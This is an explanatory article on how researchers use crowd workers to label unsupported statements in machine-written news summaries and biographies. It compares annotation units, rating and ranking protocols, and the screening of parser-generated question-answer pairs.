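# Crowdsourced annotation of factual errors in model-generated text

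## What annotators judge, and against which text

Crowdsourced annotation of factual errors is a method for finding statements in machine-written text that a chosen reference text does not support. Researchers pay people, mostly recruited online, to compare the generated text, such as a news summary or a short biography, with the reference. The annotators mark statements as supported or not supported, and the researchers combine several people's answers into one label. The method spread in research on automatic summarization around 2020, when models wrote fluently but often got the details of an article wrong.

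In this invented example, the reference text is a short news item: "A ferry with 40 passengers ran aground near Port Hale on Tuesday night. A lifeboat crew brought everyone ashore." A model uses it to generate the sentence "A ferry ran aground in thick fog near Port Hale." The right label is "not supported", because the news item doesn't mention fog. Without the words "in thick fog", the right label would be "supported".

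### Supported is not the same as true

Annotators judge whether a statement follows from the source text, regardless of whether it is true. If a summary mentions fog and the news item doesn't, the statement is unsupported, even if there was fog that night. If the news item gives the wrong day, a summary that repeats it is supported.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to put "according to the news article" in front of the summary and judge whether the result was accurate. The instructions told them to disregard whether the article itself was correct or trustworthy. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to biographies in *FACTSCORE*, arguing that the standard should be a particular source that readers trust rather than a single global truth. In this line of work, a factual error is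 therefore any statement that the reference text does not support, even if the statement is true.

The narrow question is practical because a worker can answer it without researching the subject, but some true statements then count as errors. To see how many, Min and colleagues took 30 statements that ChatGPT had written about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent.

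Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked the two questions separately. Annotators first marked the unsupported words in 2,500 one-sentence news summaries, 2,000 written by models of the time and 500 by BBC journalists. In a second round, annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the model summaries with unsupported words were true. Over 90 percent of the additions from outside the article were wrong. That figure is probably an overestimate, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged it true.

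In the first round, all three annotators marked something as unsupported in 77 percent of the journalists' summaries, against 73 to 79 percent for the models. Maynez and colleagues assumed the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) offers an explanation for such results: human writers more often add outside facts on purpose, as context, while models more often make them up. Judging summaries only against the source text therefore penalizes human writers more. A count of unsupported statements measures departure from the source, and whether that is a fault depends on the text's purpose. Maynez and colleagues held that a summary may draw on background knowledge, provided the result is correct.

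### Extrinsic and intrinsic errors

The fog in the ferry example is an extrinsic error because the reference text does not mention it. "A lifeboat ran aground near Port Hale" would be an intrinsic error. The lifeboat, the grounding and the place all occur in the news item, but the sentence combines them wrongly.

Maynez and colleagues illustrate the difference with an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary called him "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error. Another's called his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor", an intrinsic error. In their sample, 63 to 72 percent of summaries had at least one extrinsic error, depending on the model, and 17 to 20 percent had at least one intrinsic error.

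The distinction concerns where the wrong material comes from and does not settle whether a statement is true. One summary of the Goldsmith article dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. An intrinsic error can also be true. For example, a journalist may write "President Obama" above an article that mentions both Obama and the presidency without connecting them. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) sorts the names and other entities in a summary into faithful ones, true additions, false additions and intrinsic errors. These categories separate true additions from false ones but do not divide intrinsic errors in the same way.

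Most workers never see such fine classes. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) presents QASemConsistency, a protocol (a full set of rules for an annotation task) in which the final label is either "supported" or "not supported". "Not supported" covers statements that the reference text contradicts or does not address.

### News summaries and biographies

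Two collections of news articles supply much of the material. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two outlets with bullet-point highlights by their editors. XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with single-sentence summaries. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, who built XSum, compared the human-written summaries in these collections:

| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
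|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length, in words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Average sentences per summary | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Word pairs in the summary that are not in the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |

The last row matters most to an annotator. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the article, so an annotator can often find the matching sentence and compare the two. XSum summaries reword heavily and combine details from across the article. Models learn the style of the collection they train on, and their errors vary with it. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that models trained on CNN/DailyMail produced significantly more faithful sentences than models trained on XSum. Two of the XSum models made errors in more than half of their sentences, and annotators agreed less about which XSum sentences were faithful.

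XSum uses the introductory sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article. Information that appeared only in that sentence, often a person's first name, is therefore missing from the article. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, put the sentence back at the top of the article because workers struggled to spot errors without it. Maynez and colleagues left it out. A correct first name could therefore count as an error in one study and as supported in the other, so error rates on XSum are comparable only when the reference texts match.

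For biographies, the model may write from memory, and the researchers choose the reference text themselves. Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, a public database, balancing them by nationality and by how well known they were. They asked three systems for a biography of each person and had annotators check the results against English Wikipedia. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, checkable claims, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. Checking a biography takes more work than checking a news summary, because the biographies averaged 26 to 41 separate facts and the evidence might be on a page other than the person's own. Cattan and colleagues used XSum summaries and biographies, as well as answers from AI search engines, which they checked against the web pages the answers cited.

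### What the labels are for

The simplest use is to score a model. If a text has 24 statements and the reference text supports 18 of them, its score is 18/24, or 75 percent. The model's score is the average over many texts. In 2023 Min and colleagues found scores of 42 percent for InstructGPT, 58 percent for ChatGPT and 71 percent for the search-based system PerplexityAI. The score doesn't count omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less, and the average excludes texts in which the model declined to answer.

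Researchers also use human labels to test automatic checkers, which are programs that do the annotator's job. This use has become important because a language model can now check far more text than any research group could pay people to read. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label every sentence of its news summaries as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Its authors then labelled 880 of the sentences by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs in 94 percent of cases.

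*Averaging Bias* (2026) used human labels on 492 sentences to estimate how often several automatic judges err. The most accurate judge disagreed with the human labels on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the collection, and the least accurate on up to 29 percent. When a human label is wrong, a judge that gives the right answer is counted as wrong, so errors in the labels limit how well this method can measure a good judge.

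The third use is training. Maynez and colleagues trained a checker further on their annotators' labels and used it to pick the best of four candidate summaries for each article. The further training raised the share of faithful summaries only from 31.5 to 31.7 percent, and they expected a larger gain with more data.

### Who the annotators are

For years, researchers usually found annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005. Researchers and companies posted small paid tasks there, called HITs (Human Intelligence Tasks), for approved workers to complete. Kauffman (2026), who writes as one of those workers, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had once signed up and that the work typically paid too little. Amazon closed the marketplace permanently on September 30, 2026. Wang et al.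 and Cattan et al., whose protocols are among the best documented, both recruited there. New projects have to recruit elsewhere, for instance on Prolific, a platform where researchers find people for online studies.

Other projects recruit more skilled annotators or supervise them more closely. Min and colleagues used the job site Upwork to hire freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, who worked under a project manager. They noted that the task needs close reading, while crowdsourcing platforms reward speed.

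Sometimes the researchers judge the text themselves. For *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries of novels, two language technology researchers marked the errors and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Such experts know the annotation rules thoroughly, but there are few of them, and they may be too involved in the study to judge impartially.

### The rule of support

Because summaries reword their source, annotators need a rule for how far a statement may go beyond what the text literally says. Cattan and colleagues took theirs from research on textual entailment, the relation in which one text follows from another. A text T supports a statement H if there is some background knowledge K such that T and K together imply H, but K alone does not.

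Their example is an article about a man named Max, who was injured when boiling water spilled on his hand. Any reader knows that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. Together, the article and that knowledge support the statement that water hotter than 80 degrees spilled on Max's hand. They do not support the statement that water boils at 100 degrees, which is true but follows from common knowledge alone. Workers may thus use common knowledge together with the reference text, but not in place of it.

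The same principle applies to web search. Workers could look up a difficult term, such as the golf score "six-under-par", but could not go online to verify something missing from the reference text. In the ferry example, a worker may look up "aground" but not the weather on Tuesday night.

Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators to be strict. If a document gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, it does not support the statement that the subway opened in "late 1904". But they also list cases that strictness does not settle. Suppose a text gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the annotator must know that these three films make up the trilogy. The rule allows common knowledge but does not define it, so annotators have to judge for themselves whether this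 counts.

### From raw text to final label

Annotation involves judgement, so researchers report how well their annotators agree, usually as a kappa or an alpha. Both measure agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Correcting for chance matters because two workers who answer "supported" almost every time will often agree, even if neither has read the text. Wang and colleagues, for instance, reached an alpha of 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.34 on XSum, even after restoring the missing sentences.

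Researchers first choose the texts and the unit, which is the piece of generated text that receives one label. A unit can be a whole summary, a sentence or something smaller. If software produces the units, someone has to remove the meaningless ones before the paid work starts. The researchers then decide whether workers will judge each unit in one step or several, recruit and train the workers, and set the pay. Usually two or three people judge each unit. The researchers calculate agreement between their answers and choose a final label by majority vote or discussion. Finally, they test whether the labels are correct, for example by rereading cases that were labeled differently in an earlier study of the same texts.

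## Choosing what each worker judges and how they answer

Judging smaller units of text shows more precisely where errors lie, but workers must make more judgements and researchers need a way to divide the text.

Cattan and colleagues compare several units on one summary from XSum. The reference text is an article about a 25-year-old man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Laboratory tests confirmed that he had measles, but a post-mortem could not establish whether it was the main cause of his death. An inquest was due to open on Tuesday. According to the model's summary, an inquest into the death of "a man who died of measles" had already opened and adjourned, after the post-mortem "failed to establish how he got the illness".

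The summary contains three errors. In fact, nobody yet knew what the man had died of, the inquest had not opened, and the examination had failed to establish the cause of death, not the source of the infection.

### Whole summaries and sentences

If workers judge the whole summary, each one reads the article and the summary and gives a single verdict, in this example "not supported". A summary with one wrong digit would get the same verdict, so researchers learn that something is wrong, but not what or how much.

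A rating scale can express the degree of error, but people use scales differently. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 of the papers reported human judgements of such summaries, and 37 of those collected one judgement per summary. They then compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three annotators rated each summary as a whole. In the other, three annotators judged whether the source supported each clause, yes or no, and the summary's score was the share of clauses marked as supported. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

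The smaller unit does not explain all of that drop. The comparison changed the unit and the answer format together, and for the stories, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier project with different annotators. An average of many yes/no answers also varies less than a single overall rating, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The gap was smallest, 11.7 against 9.3, for biomedical summaries from models that the researchers had prevented from copying long phrases. Copied clauses are easy to check, so they may account for part of the advantage elsewhere.

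If workers judge each sentence separately, researchers at least know which sentence contains the error. This does not help with the measles summary, which is a single sentence. Longer texts are also a problem because one sentence can make several claims. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

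Researchers can add a "partially supported" option for sentences that mix supported and unsupported facts, but Min and colleagues argue that its definition may be subjective and that annotators may disagree about it. Under a stricter rule, annotators mark a sentence unsupported if any part of it is. A biography with two thirds of its facts right can then score zero, the same as one with a tenth right.

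### Atomic facts

Min and colleagues therefore chose the atomic fact, which they define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They split each biography into sentences and had InstructGPT break each sentence into facts. Human annotators then revised the list, splitting the model's facts in 18 percent of cases and merging them in 34 percent. These revisions suggest that it isn't obvious what counts as one piece of information. A second group of annotators then labelled the facts.

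How the sentence is cut affects the score, because every fact has equal weight. One biography names three television programmes in which Ylona Garcia appeared, and Wikipedia supported one of the three appearances. The sentence became eight atomic facts:

| Atomic facts | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia appeared in various TV shows; she appeared in *ASAP*; what the letters ASAP stand for; *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
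| Garcia appeared in each of the two other programmes (two facts) | Not supported |
| Each of those programmes is a TV show (two facts) | Irrelevant |

Half of the facts are supported, but only a third of the appearances are. Workers label a fact "irrelevant" if it only elaborates on an unsupported fact or if it is about something else entirely, such as a sentence about an actor called William Estes in a biography of John Estes. Min and colleagues include irrelevant facts in the total when they calculate the score, so these facts lower it as much as unsupported ones do.

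Cattan and colleagues had GPT-4o split the measles summary into atomic facts using Min and colleagues' instructions, and it produced five. The article supports only one, that a post-mortem examination took place, so the score is 1/5. One of the other four, "The man died of measles", combines two relations. The article supports that a man died, but not that measles was the cause. The worker has to reject both together, so a researcher cannot tell from the label alone whether the cause of death is wrong or nobody died. Anyone with the article can work this out, but a program that uses the labels to correct the summary has less information.

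### Highlighted words

Workers can also mark the unsupported words in the text, as Maynez and colleagues had them do. The text doesn't need to be split up beforehand, and the mark shows exactly which words the worker objected to.

Labeling individual words is difficult because words are often wrong only in combination. The measles summary comes from CLIFF, a collection of summaries that Cao and Wang had annotators label word by word in 2021. The annotators marked words including "how he got the illness", but that phrase also implies that the man got the illness, which the article supports. The error is in the link between the phrase and "failed to establish", so highlighting words can't isolate it.

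Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, labelled such links directly, as pairs of grammatically connected words. In one example, the pair "arrested" and "games" is unsupported because no games were arrested, while the pair "seven" and "games" is supported because there were seven games. They derived these labels from highlighted words, marking a pair as unsupported if either word was highlighted. A highlight on "games" would therefore make both pairs unsupported, so the rule cannot always recover the link the annotator had in mind. Training automatic checkers on the highlights still worked better than training them on sentence labels, especially on XSum.

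Workers also have to decide where a highlight begins and ends. One may mark "fog" and another "in thick fog" for the same error. In *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting such errors, the same output from one detector scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the human labels covered characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used with each. Results for highlighted text are comparable only if the unit and the metric are the same.

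Benchmarks with human-labelled spans rarely cover more than one kind of task. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) lists only two earlier ones that do. Most of the other benchmarks it reviews label whole responses or sentences, or cover only one task.

### Question-answer pairs

Cattan and colleagues cut the text into relations instead. In linguistics, a predicate is a word that stands for an event or state, such as "bought" or "death". Its arguments fill in who was involved, what was affected, when, how and so on. Consider their sentence "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile". A style of logical notation known as neo-Davidsonian semantics represents the buying as an event *e* and lists the arguments separately:

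∃e: Buying(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Theme(e, book) ∧ Time(e, yesterday)

"Mary bought a book yesterday" contains four claims: a purchase took place, Mary made it, the item was a book, and the purchase happened yesterday. If Mary actually bought the book last week, only the last claim is wrong.

Workers don't need to learn the notation, because each argument can become a question and answer. "Who bought something? Mary" covers the buyer, and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday" covers the time. The buying produces three pairs, and the giving produces four. "Someone" and "something" stand in for the other arguments, so each pair covers one relation and as little else as possible.

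A program called a parser generates question-answer pairs for the verbs and event nouns, such as "examination", that it finds in a text. Cattan and colleagues trained their parser on two existing collections of sentences with such pairs, one for verbs and one for event nouns.

The worker sees the article on the left and the summary on the right. The interface highlights one predicate in the summary and shows all its question-answer pairs together, each with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. If a pair is hard to judge, the worker can turn it into a statement. "What did someone open? An investigation" becomes "Someone opened an investigation", and the worker judges whether the article supports it.

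For the measles summary the parser produced twelve pairs:

| Predicate | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| died | Who died? A man | How someone died? From measles |
| got | Who got something? A man. What did someone get? Measles | |
| opened | | What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man |
| failed | What failed to do something? The post-mortem | What did something fail to do? Establish how he got the illness |
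| establish | What didn't establish something? The post-mortem | What didn't something establish? How he got the illness |
| examination | A pair about when, and: Who was examined? A man who died of measles | Why was someone examined? To establish how he got the illness |

The man's death and its cause now have separate labels, and so do his illness and the examination's failure to explain it. The score, which is the share of pairs that are supported, is 7/12, compared with 1/5 with atomic facts.

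The pairs locate errors well here, but the higher score is not a more exact count of them. The fraction depends on how many pairs the parser writes about each error. Three of the five unsupported pairs come from the same mistake, about what the examination failed to establish. The inquest's adjournment is also wrong but has no pair. One pair counts as supported although its answer, "A man who died of measles", repeats the unsupported cause of death.

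An older automatic method also uses questions and also gives the summary 1/5. A program picks noun phrases from the summary and generates a question that each phrase answers. A second program answers the question from the article, and the phrase counts as supported if the two answers match. But the questions include other details from the summary, which may be wrong. "Who died of measles?" has no good answer in the article, so "a man" counts as unsupported, although a man did die. The only phrase that passes is "an inquest", in answer to a question about what has been opened and adjourned. The method misses an error here, because the inquest had not opened.

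### Evidence for the smaller unit

Across their dataset, Cattan and colleagues got an average of 6.3 question-answer pairs per sentence, compared with 4.1 atomic facts from Min and colleagues' method. For 27 percent of predicates, workers found some pairs supported and others not, a distinction that a single label per predicate would have lost. For the other 73 percent, a single label would have given the same information.

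Cattan and colleagues also tested whether the scores match people's overall impressions. They showed annotators a reference text with two generated texts and asked, on a five-point scale, which of the two was more consistent with it. They compared the answers with the difference between the two texts' shares of supported pairs. For 37 pairs of news summaries, the rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.11 for scores from CLIFF's word-by-word labels and 0.2 for scores from the older question method.

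On 16 pairs of biographies, the correlation was 0.71 for question-answer pairs, 0.67 for atomic facts and 0.81 for the older question method. That is too few comparisons to show that any of the three is better. Cattan and colleagues give no figure for atomic facts on the news summaries, so their test doesn't establish that question-answer pairs score texts better than atomic facts do. The stronger argument for question-answer pairs is that they are smaller and locate errors more exactly. Validating small units against a preference between whole texts is also a little awkward, because they are meant to replace that kind of broad judgement.

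Cattan and colleagues tested the effect of the question form itself on a model, but not on people. When they rewrote the question-answer pairs as plain statements, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. An even smaller model did the rewriting and may have introduced mistakes.

The main drawback is the number of judgements workers have to make. The 492 sentences in the dataset became 3,098 pairs, and three workers annotated each text. Some of the questions are also odd ("What didn't something establish?"), and the researchers have to screen out others that make no sense.

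Judging only some of the units in a long text can save work. Krishna and colleagues compared scores based on a random half of each summary's clauses with scores based on all of them. The two sets of scores ranked the summaries similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (another rank correlation, where 1 is again a perfect match), but annotators' scores varied more. The shortcut suits projects that need only scores, because any errors in the unjudged half stay unmarked.

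Even question-answer pairs sometimes combine two claims, because the parser covers verbs and event nouns but not adjectives. If the article mentions John's red car and the summary says that his blue car was damaged, the pair is "What was damaged? John's blue car". The worker can't reject the colour without also rejecting the damage. Neither question-answer pairs nor atomic facts capture how events relate to each other. "John missed the train and arrived late" gets the same pairs as "John arrived late and missed the train", although the second sentence swaps the cause and the consequence.

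### Yes/no, rating or ranking

Workers usually give yes/no answers about small units, because a single relation leaves little room for degrees. With whole summaries, they usually either rate each one or rank several against each other. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) compared rating with ranking on Mechanical Turk. They used 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with summaries of every article by four models. Each block of work contained five articles and their twenty summaries. Three workers judged each block, and no worker could do more than two blocks.

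For the rating, workers scored each summary's consistency with the article from 1 ("Very Poor") to 5 ("Very Good"). For the ranking, called best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least consistent of the four summaries. Comparing every pair of summaries would give a fuller ranking, but the number of judgements grows with the square of the number of summaries.

Tang and colleagues also tried an extended version of each format. They used a ten-point scale for ratings, and they had workers who picked the best and worst summary also score the difference between the two on a three-point scale.

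The researchers measured reliability in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha shows how much workers agreed about individual summaries. For split-half reliability, the researchers divided the annotations into two groups and correlated the groups' results for the models, which shows whether a second set of workers would put the models in a similar order.

| | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
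|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with size of difference | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, having workers pick the best and worst summaries (best-worst scaling) was far more reliable than having them rate each one on a five-point scale, probably because the summaries were so similar. The four models' average ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, and many summaries got a 4 or a 5. Workers who have to choose must look for differences they could ignore when rating. On XSum, where the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, the two methods were about equally reliable at ranking the models. With only four models, small differences in split-half reliability mean little.

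Ratings also shifted over time. A week later, 43 workers repeated their annotations, which they had not been told they would be asked to do. On the five-point scale, a worker's new rating differed from the old one by 0.92 points on average, several times the gap between the best and worst model on CNN/DailyMail. This makes any single rating unreliable, though averaging hundreds of ratings cancels out much of the noise.

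Tang and colleagues consider the ranking of models more important than agreement on single summaries, because the usual aim is to find the best model. Best-worst scaling is a sound choice for this when the models are close. It is much less suitable for testing an automatic checker, because that requires a reliable label for each item, and the best alpha in the study was only 0.31. A ranking also doesn't show how many errors a summary contains. Workers had to pick a best and a worst summary even if all four were equally consistent with the article, so the "worst" summary may contain no errors.

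## Screening out meaningless generated questions

A parser that turns thousands of sentences into question-answer pairs will get some wrong. Workers cannot sensibly judge a pair that is meaningless or misrepresents the generated text, so someone has to find these pairs before the paid work starts.

### How the parser goes wrong

Every question that Cattan and colleagues' parser generates needs a verb. If the predicate is already a verb, such as "bought", the parser can reuse it. If the predicate is a noun, such as "examination", the parser has to produce the related verb, "examined", and most of the meaningless questions come from this step.

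One news summary describes a man "kidnapped by Islamist militants in Mali" and released after more than two years in captivity. For "militants", the parser generated "Where did someone militantise?" The noun refers to people, not to an event, and the verb does not exist. For "captivity", it generated "Who was captained?", which uses a real verb with an unrelated meaning.

In rarer cases, the parser produces a relation that isn't in the text. In another summary, police arrested a murder suspect after a man's body was found in a Cambridgeshire house. The parser produced "Where was someone arrested? At a house in Cambridgeshire", but the sentence doesn't give the place of the arrest.

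Cattan and colleagues also tested the parser against pairs written by people. Its F1 score, which falls when the parser misses a pair or adds one the annotators did not have, was 75.9 out of 100 for verbs and 72.4 for event nouns. A missing pair lowers F1 as much as a meaningless one, so these scores do not mean that a quarter of the parser's pairs are meaningless.

Sometimes the summary sentence is garbled. *FEQA*, which presents an automatic checker of the older question-based type, includes a sentence about "Miss Bruck, 22, from maybe". The resulting question was "How long has Miss Bruck, 22 from not been seen for?" The wording is clumsy, but a reader can still tell that the answer is "six months".

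### What workers do with a bad pair

A worker who sees "Where did someone militantise?" can only choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One worker may reject the pair because the article doesn't mention any such thing, while another may guess that the question is about where the militants were active and accept it. Their disagreement then has nothing to do with the summary's accuracy. Workers in *FEQA*'s pilot study had the same trouble with incoherent summary sentences, so the final task first asked whether a sentence made sense.

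Researchers can instead give workers a rule, as Wang and colleagues did when they told workers to mark ungrammatical summary sentences as inconsistent with the article. This rule is defensible for summary sentences because the model being tested wrote them, but applying it to generated questions would count the parser's mistakes against the summarization model.

The misplaced arrest could do more damage because workers may well agree about it. If the article doesn't place the arrest at the house, careful workers will all answer "not supported". They have judged the pair correctly, but the summary is marked for an error it doesn't contain. If the article does say that police made the arrest at the house, the summary gets credit for a statement it doesn't include. Agreement is high in both cases, so the agreement score doesn't reveal the problem.

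### The check in QASemConsistency

Cattan and colleagues therefore added a preliminary step, described in an appendix to their paper. An annotator checked whether each pair

1. could be understood, and
2. correctly stated a relation in the generated text.

"Where did someone militantise?" fails the first test. For most readers, "Who was captained?" also fails it when asked about a sentence describing a hostage. The pair about the arrest easily passes the first test but fails the second, so a checker who looks only for odd language will miss it.

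A pair can pass both tests despite poor grammar. "How someone died? From measles" stays because its meaning is clear and it matches the summary. The checker does not have to judge whether the pair is true or whether the article supports it, so they can work from the summary alone. This helps to explain why, as Cattan and colleagues report, checking 500 pairs took less than an hour, or about seven seconds per pair.

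At that rate, checking the 3,098 pairs in the dataset would take a little over six hours. The screening probably took longer, because those are only the pairs that passed it and were then labelled by workers. If the checker discarded one pair in ten, there were about 3,440 to begin with, and screening them took up to seven hours. Labelling still took far more effort, because three workers had to read each article.

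Cattan and colleagues do not report how many pairs the checker discarded. The data file description in the project's code repository, Cattan's *QASemConsistency*, lists fields for each pair's question, answer and labels, but none for rejected pairs. Readers therefore can't tell how often the parser failed, or whether it failed more often on one model's sentences than on another's.

Agreement also can't be measured with only one checker. Someone spending seven seconds on a pair could easily overlook the misplaced house, since all the words in the answer do occur in the sentence. A strict checker might also throw out "What didn't something establish?", which is odd but valid. A second person could have checked a random 500 pairs in less than an hour, which would have shown how often two people agree on what to discard.

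The check also can't recover a false statement for which the parser generated no pair, because it only deletes pairs.

### How often generated questions are bad

Two studies from 2020 give rates for the older question-based checkers. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions that their checker, QAGS, had generated from XSum summaries:

| Problem | Share of questions | Usual source of the problem |
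|---|---|---|
| The question is nonsensical | 8.75% | The question generator |
| The question is clear, but the summary doesn't answer it | 3% | The question generator |
| The question is clear, but the article doesn't answer it | 8.25% | The summary, which contains an invented fact |

Only the first two rows describe bad questions, so their rate is just under 12 percent. Questions in the last row mostly work as intended.

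For *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab checked 100 generated questions and judged about 94 percent to be mostly grammatical and correct for the intended answer. About 6 percent were bad, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent. The two studies also used different standards, so the figures don't show that either program wrote better questions.

Both programs relied on BART, a language model from 2019, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates also do not apply to Cattan and colleagues' parser, because QAGS and *FEQA* build questions around names and noun phrases and do not have to turn nouns into verbs, the step that produced "militantise".

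A question can also be clear and faithful to the summary but of little use for finding errors. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested whether human-quality questions would let question-answering checkers locate errors. They concluded that the method has fundamental problems that stronger models alone cannot fix. One problem that screening won't fix either is that a question can repeat an unsupported detail from the summary, as "Who died of measles?" does.

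### Automatic filters

Wang and colleagues filtered their questions automatically. For each summary, they generated 100 candidates, cut off any text after the first question mark, and removed exact duplicates and questions of fewer than three words or symbols. They then ran a question-answering model on the rest and dropped those for which it found no answer. Of the remaining questions, they kept the 20 to which the generator assigned the highest probability.

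The 8.75 percent of questions that were nonsensical remained after this filtering. Some of them may have been rejected questions that the program put back at random when fewer than 20 survived. The duplicate filter was also weak because it caught only exact copies, and Wang and colleagues often found several questions that differed slightly in wording. In an annotation project, such near-copies would require extra judgements and give one fact more weight in the score.

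The filter for unanswerable questions needs the most care. In the ferry example from the beginning, the summary adds "in thick fog" to a news item that doesn't mention fog. A parser might generate the question "In what did something run aground?" with the answer "Thick fog", which is in the summary but not in the news item. If researchers delete every question that can't be answered from the news item, they delete the only pair that records the error, and the summary gets a perfect score. The model therefore has to look for answers in the generated text, where a missing answer suggests a bad question. A missing answer in the reference text suggests a factual error, and *FEQA* counts it as one.

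Searching the reference text for answers would also remove sound questions, because the models of 2020 often failed to find answers in long articles. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the model answered 32.5 percent of the questions incorrectly when it used the article and 1.75 percent when it used the summary. In one case, the article described a team of scientists collecting DNA from mummified birds, but the model found no answer in it to a question about who had used DNA samples.

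Strict grammar rules carry a similar risk. *FEQA* gives the example "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" The summary's answer was Dean Marney, while the article's was Ross Wallace. A grammar filter might well delete this question, although it exposes a real error.

An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, could also attempt the second of Cattan and colleagues' tests by checking whether the summary implies that "someone was arrested at a house in Cambridgeshire". Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) measured such a filter in *QAMPARI* on a different task, building a set of questions with many answers. Their software looked for Wikipedia sentences that supported facts from a database. It often picked the wrong ones, such as sentences on the page about *The Goonies* that mention Steven Spielberg but not as its screenwriter. The entailment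 model removed 70 percent of the wrong matches and 7.5 percent of the right ones.

A filter with those rates would be a poor choice where bad items are rare, because it could remove more good items than bad ones. Suppose a parser generates 3,100 good pairs and 300 bad ones. The filter would remove 210 bad pairs and about 230 good ones, reducing the share of bad pairs from 9 to 3 percent. It would make more sense to have the program flag doubtful pairs and let a person decide. The person would have to look at about 440 pairs instead of 3,400, though the 90 bad pairs that the program missed would stay in.

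### Review by crowd workers

Crowd workers can also do the screening. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) collected questions that break a public claim into steps for a fact-checker. Workers wrote the questions themselves after reading a professional fact-check of the claim. Each question had to make sense on its own, which ruled out questions like "why did he do that".

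A separate group of workers then flagged questions that were nonsensical or redundant, or that only reworded the claim. They also rejected questions of the form "What evidence is there that [claim] is true?", which don't break the claim down. Workers replaced the rejected questions. In a further round, workers edited unclear questions, for example by adding the year a statistic referred to, and could add questions if the existing ones did not cover the claim.

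Cattan and colleagues' check only removes pairs, whereas this procedure repairs them and fills gaps. In the Cambridgeshire summary, it would change the bad pair to "Where was someone found dead? At a house in Cambridgeshire", so the location would still get a label. But repairing pairs takes longer than deleting them, and an editor can introduce new mistakes.

Reviewers also make mistakes. When crowd workers checked the answers in *QAMPARI*, Amouyal and colleagues deliberately made 10 percent of the items wrong and rejected workers who failed to spot them. They also rechecked all the answers that workers had marked as incorrect and 5 percent of those marked as correct. A project with a single checker could similarly mix in some pairs with misplaced locations and count how many the checker catches.

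### The effect on scores

Suppose a summary has ten good pairs, of which the article supports eight. Its score should be 80 percent. Two mistakes in the screening can change it a great deal:

| Result of the screening | Supported pairs / all pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ten good pairs remain | 8/10 | 80% |
| Two bad pairs remain, and workers reject both | 8/12 | 67% |
| Two bad pairs remain, and workers accept both | 10/12 | 83% |
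| Two supported pairs are missing | 6/8 | 75% |
| Two unsupported pairs are missing | 8/8 | 100% |

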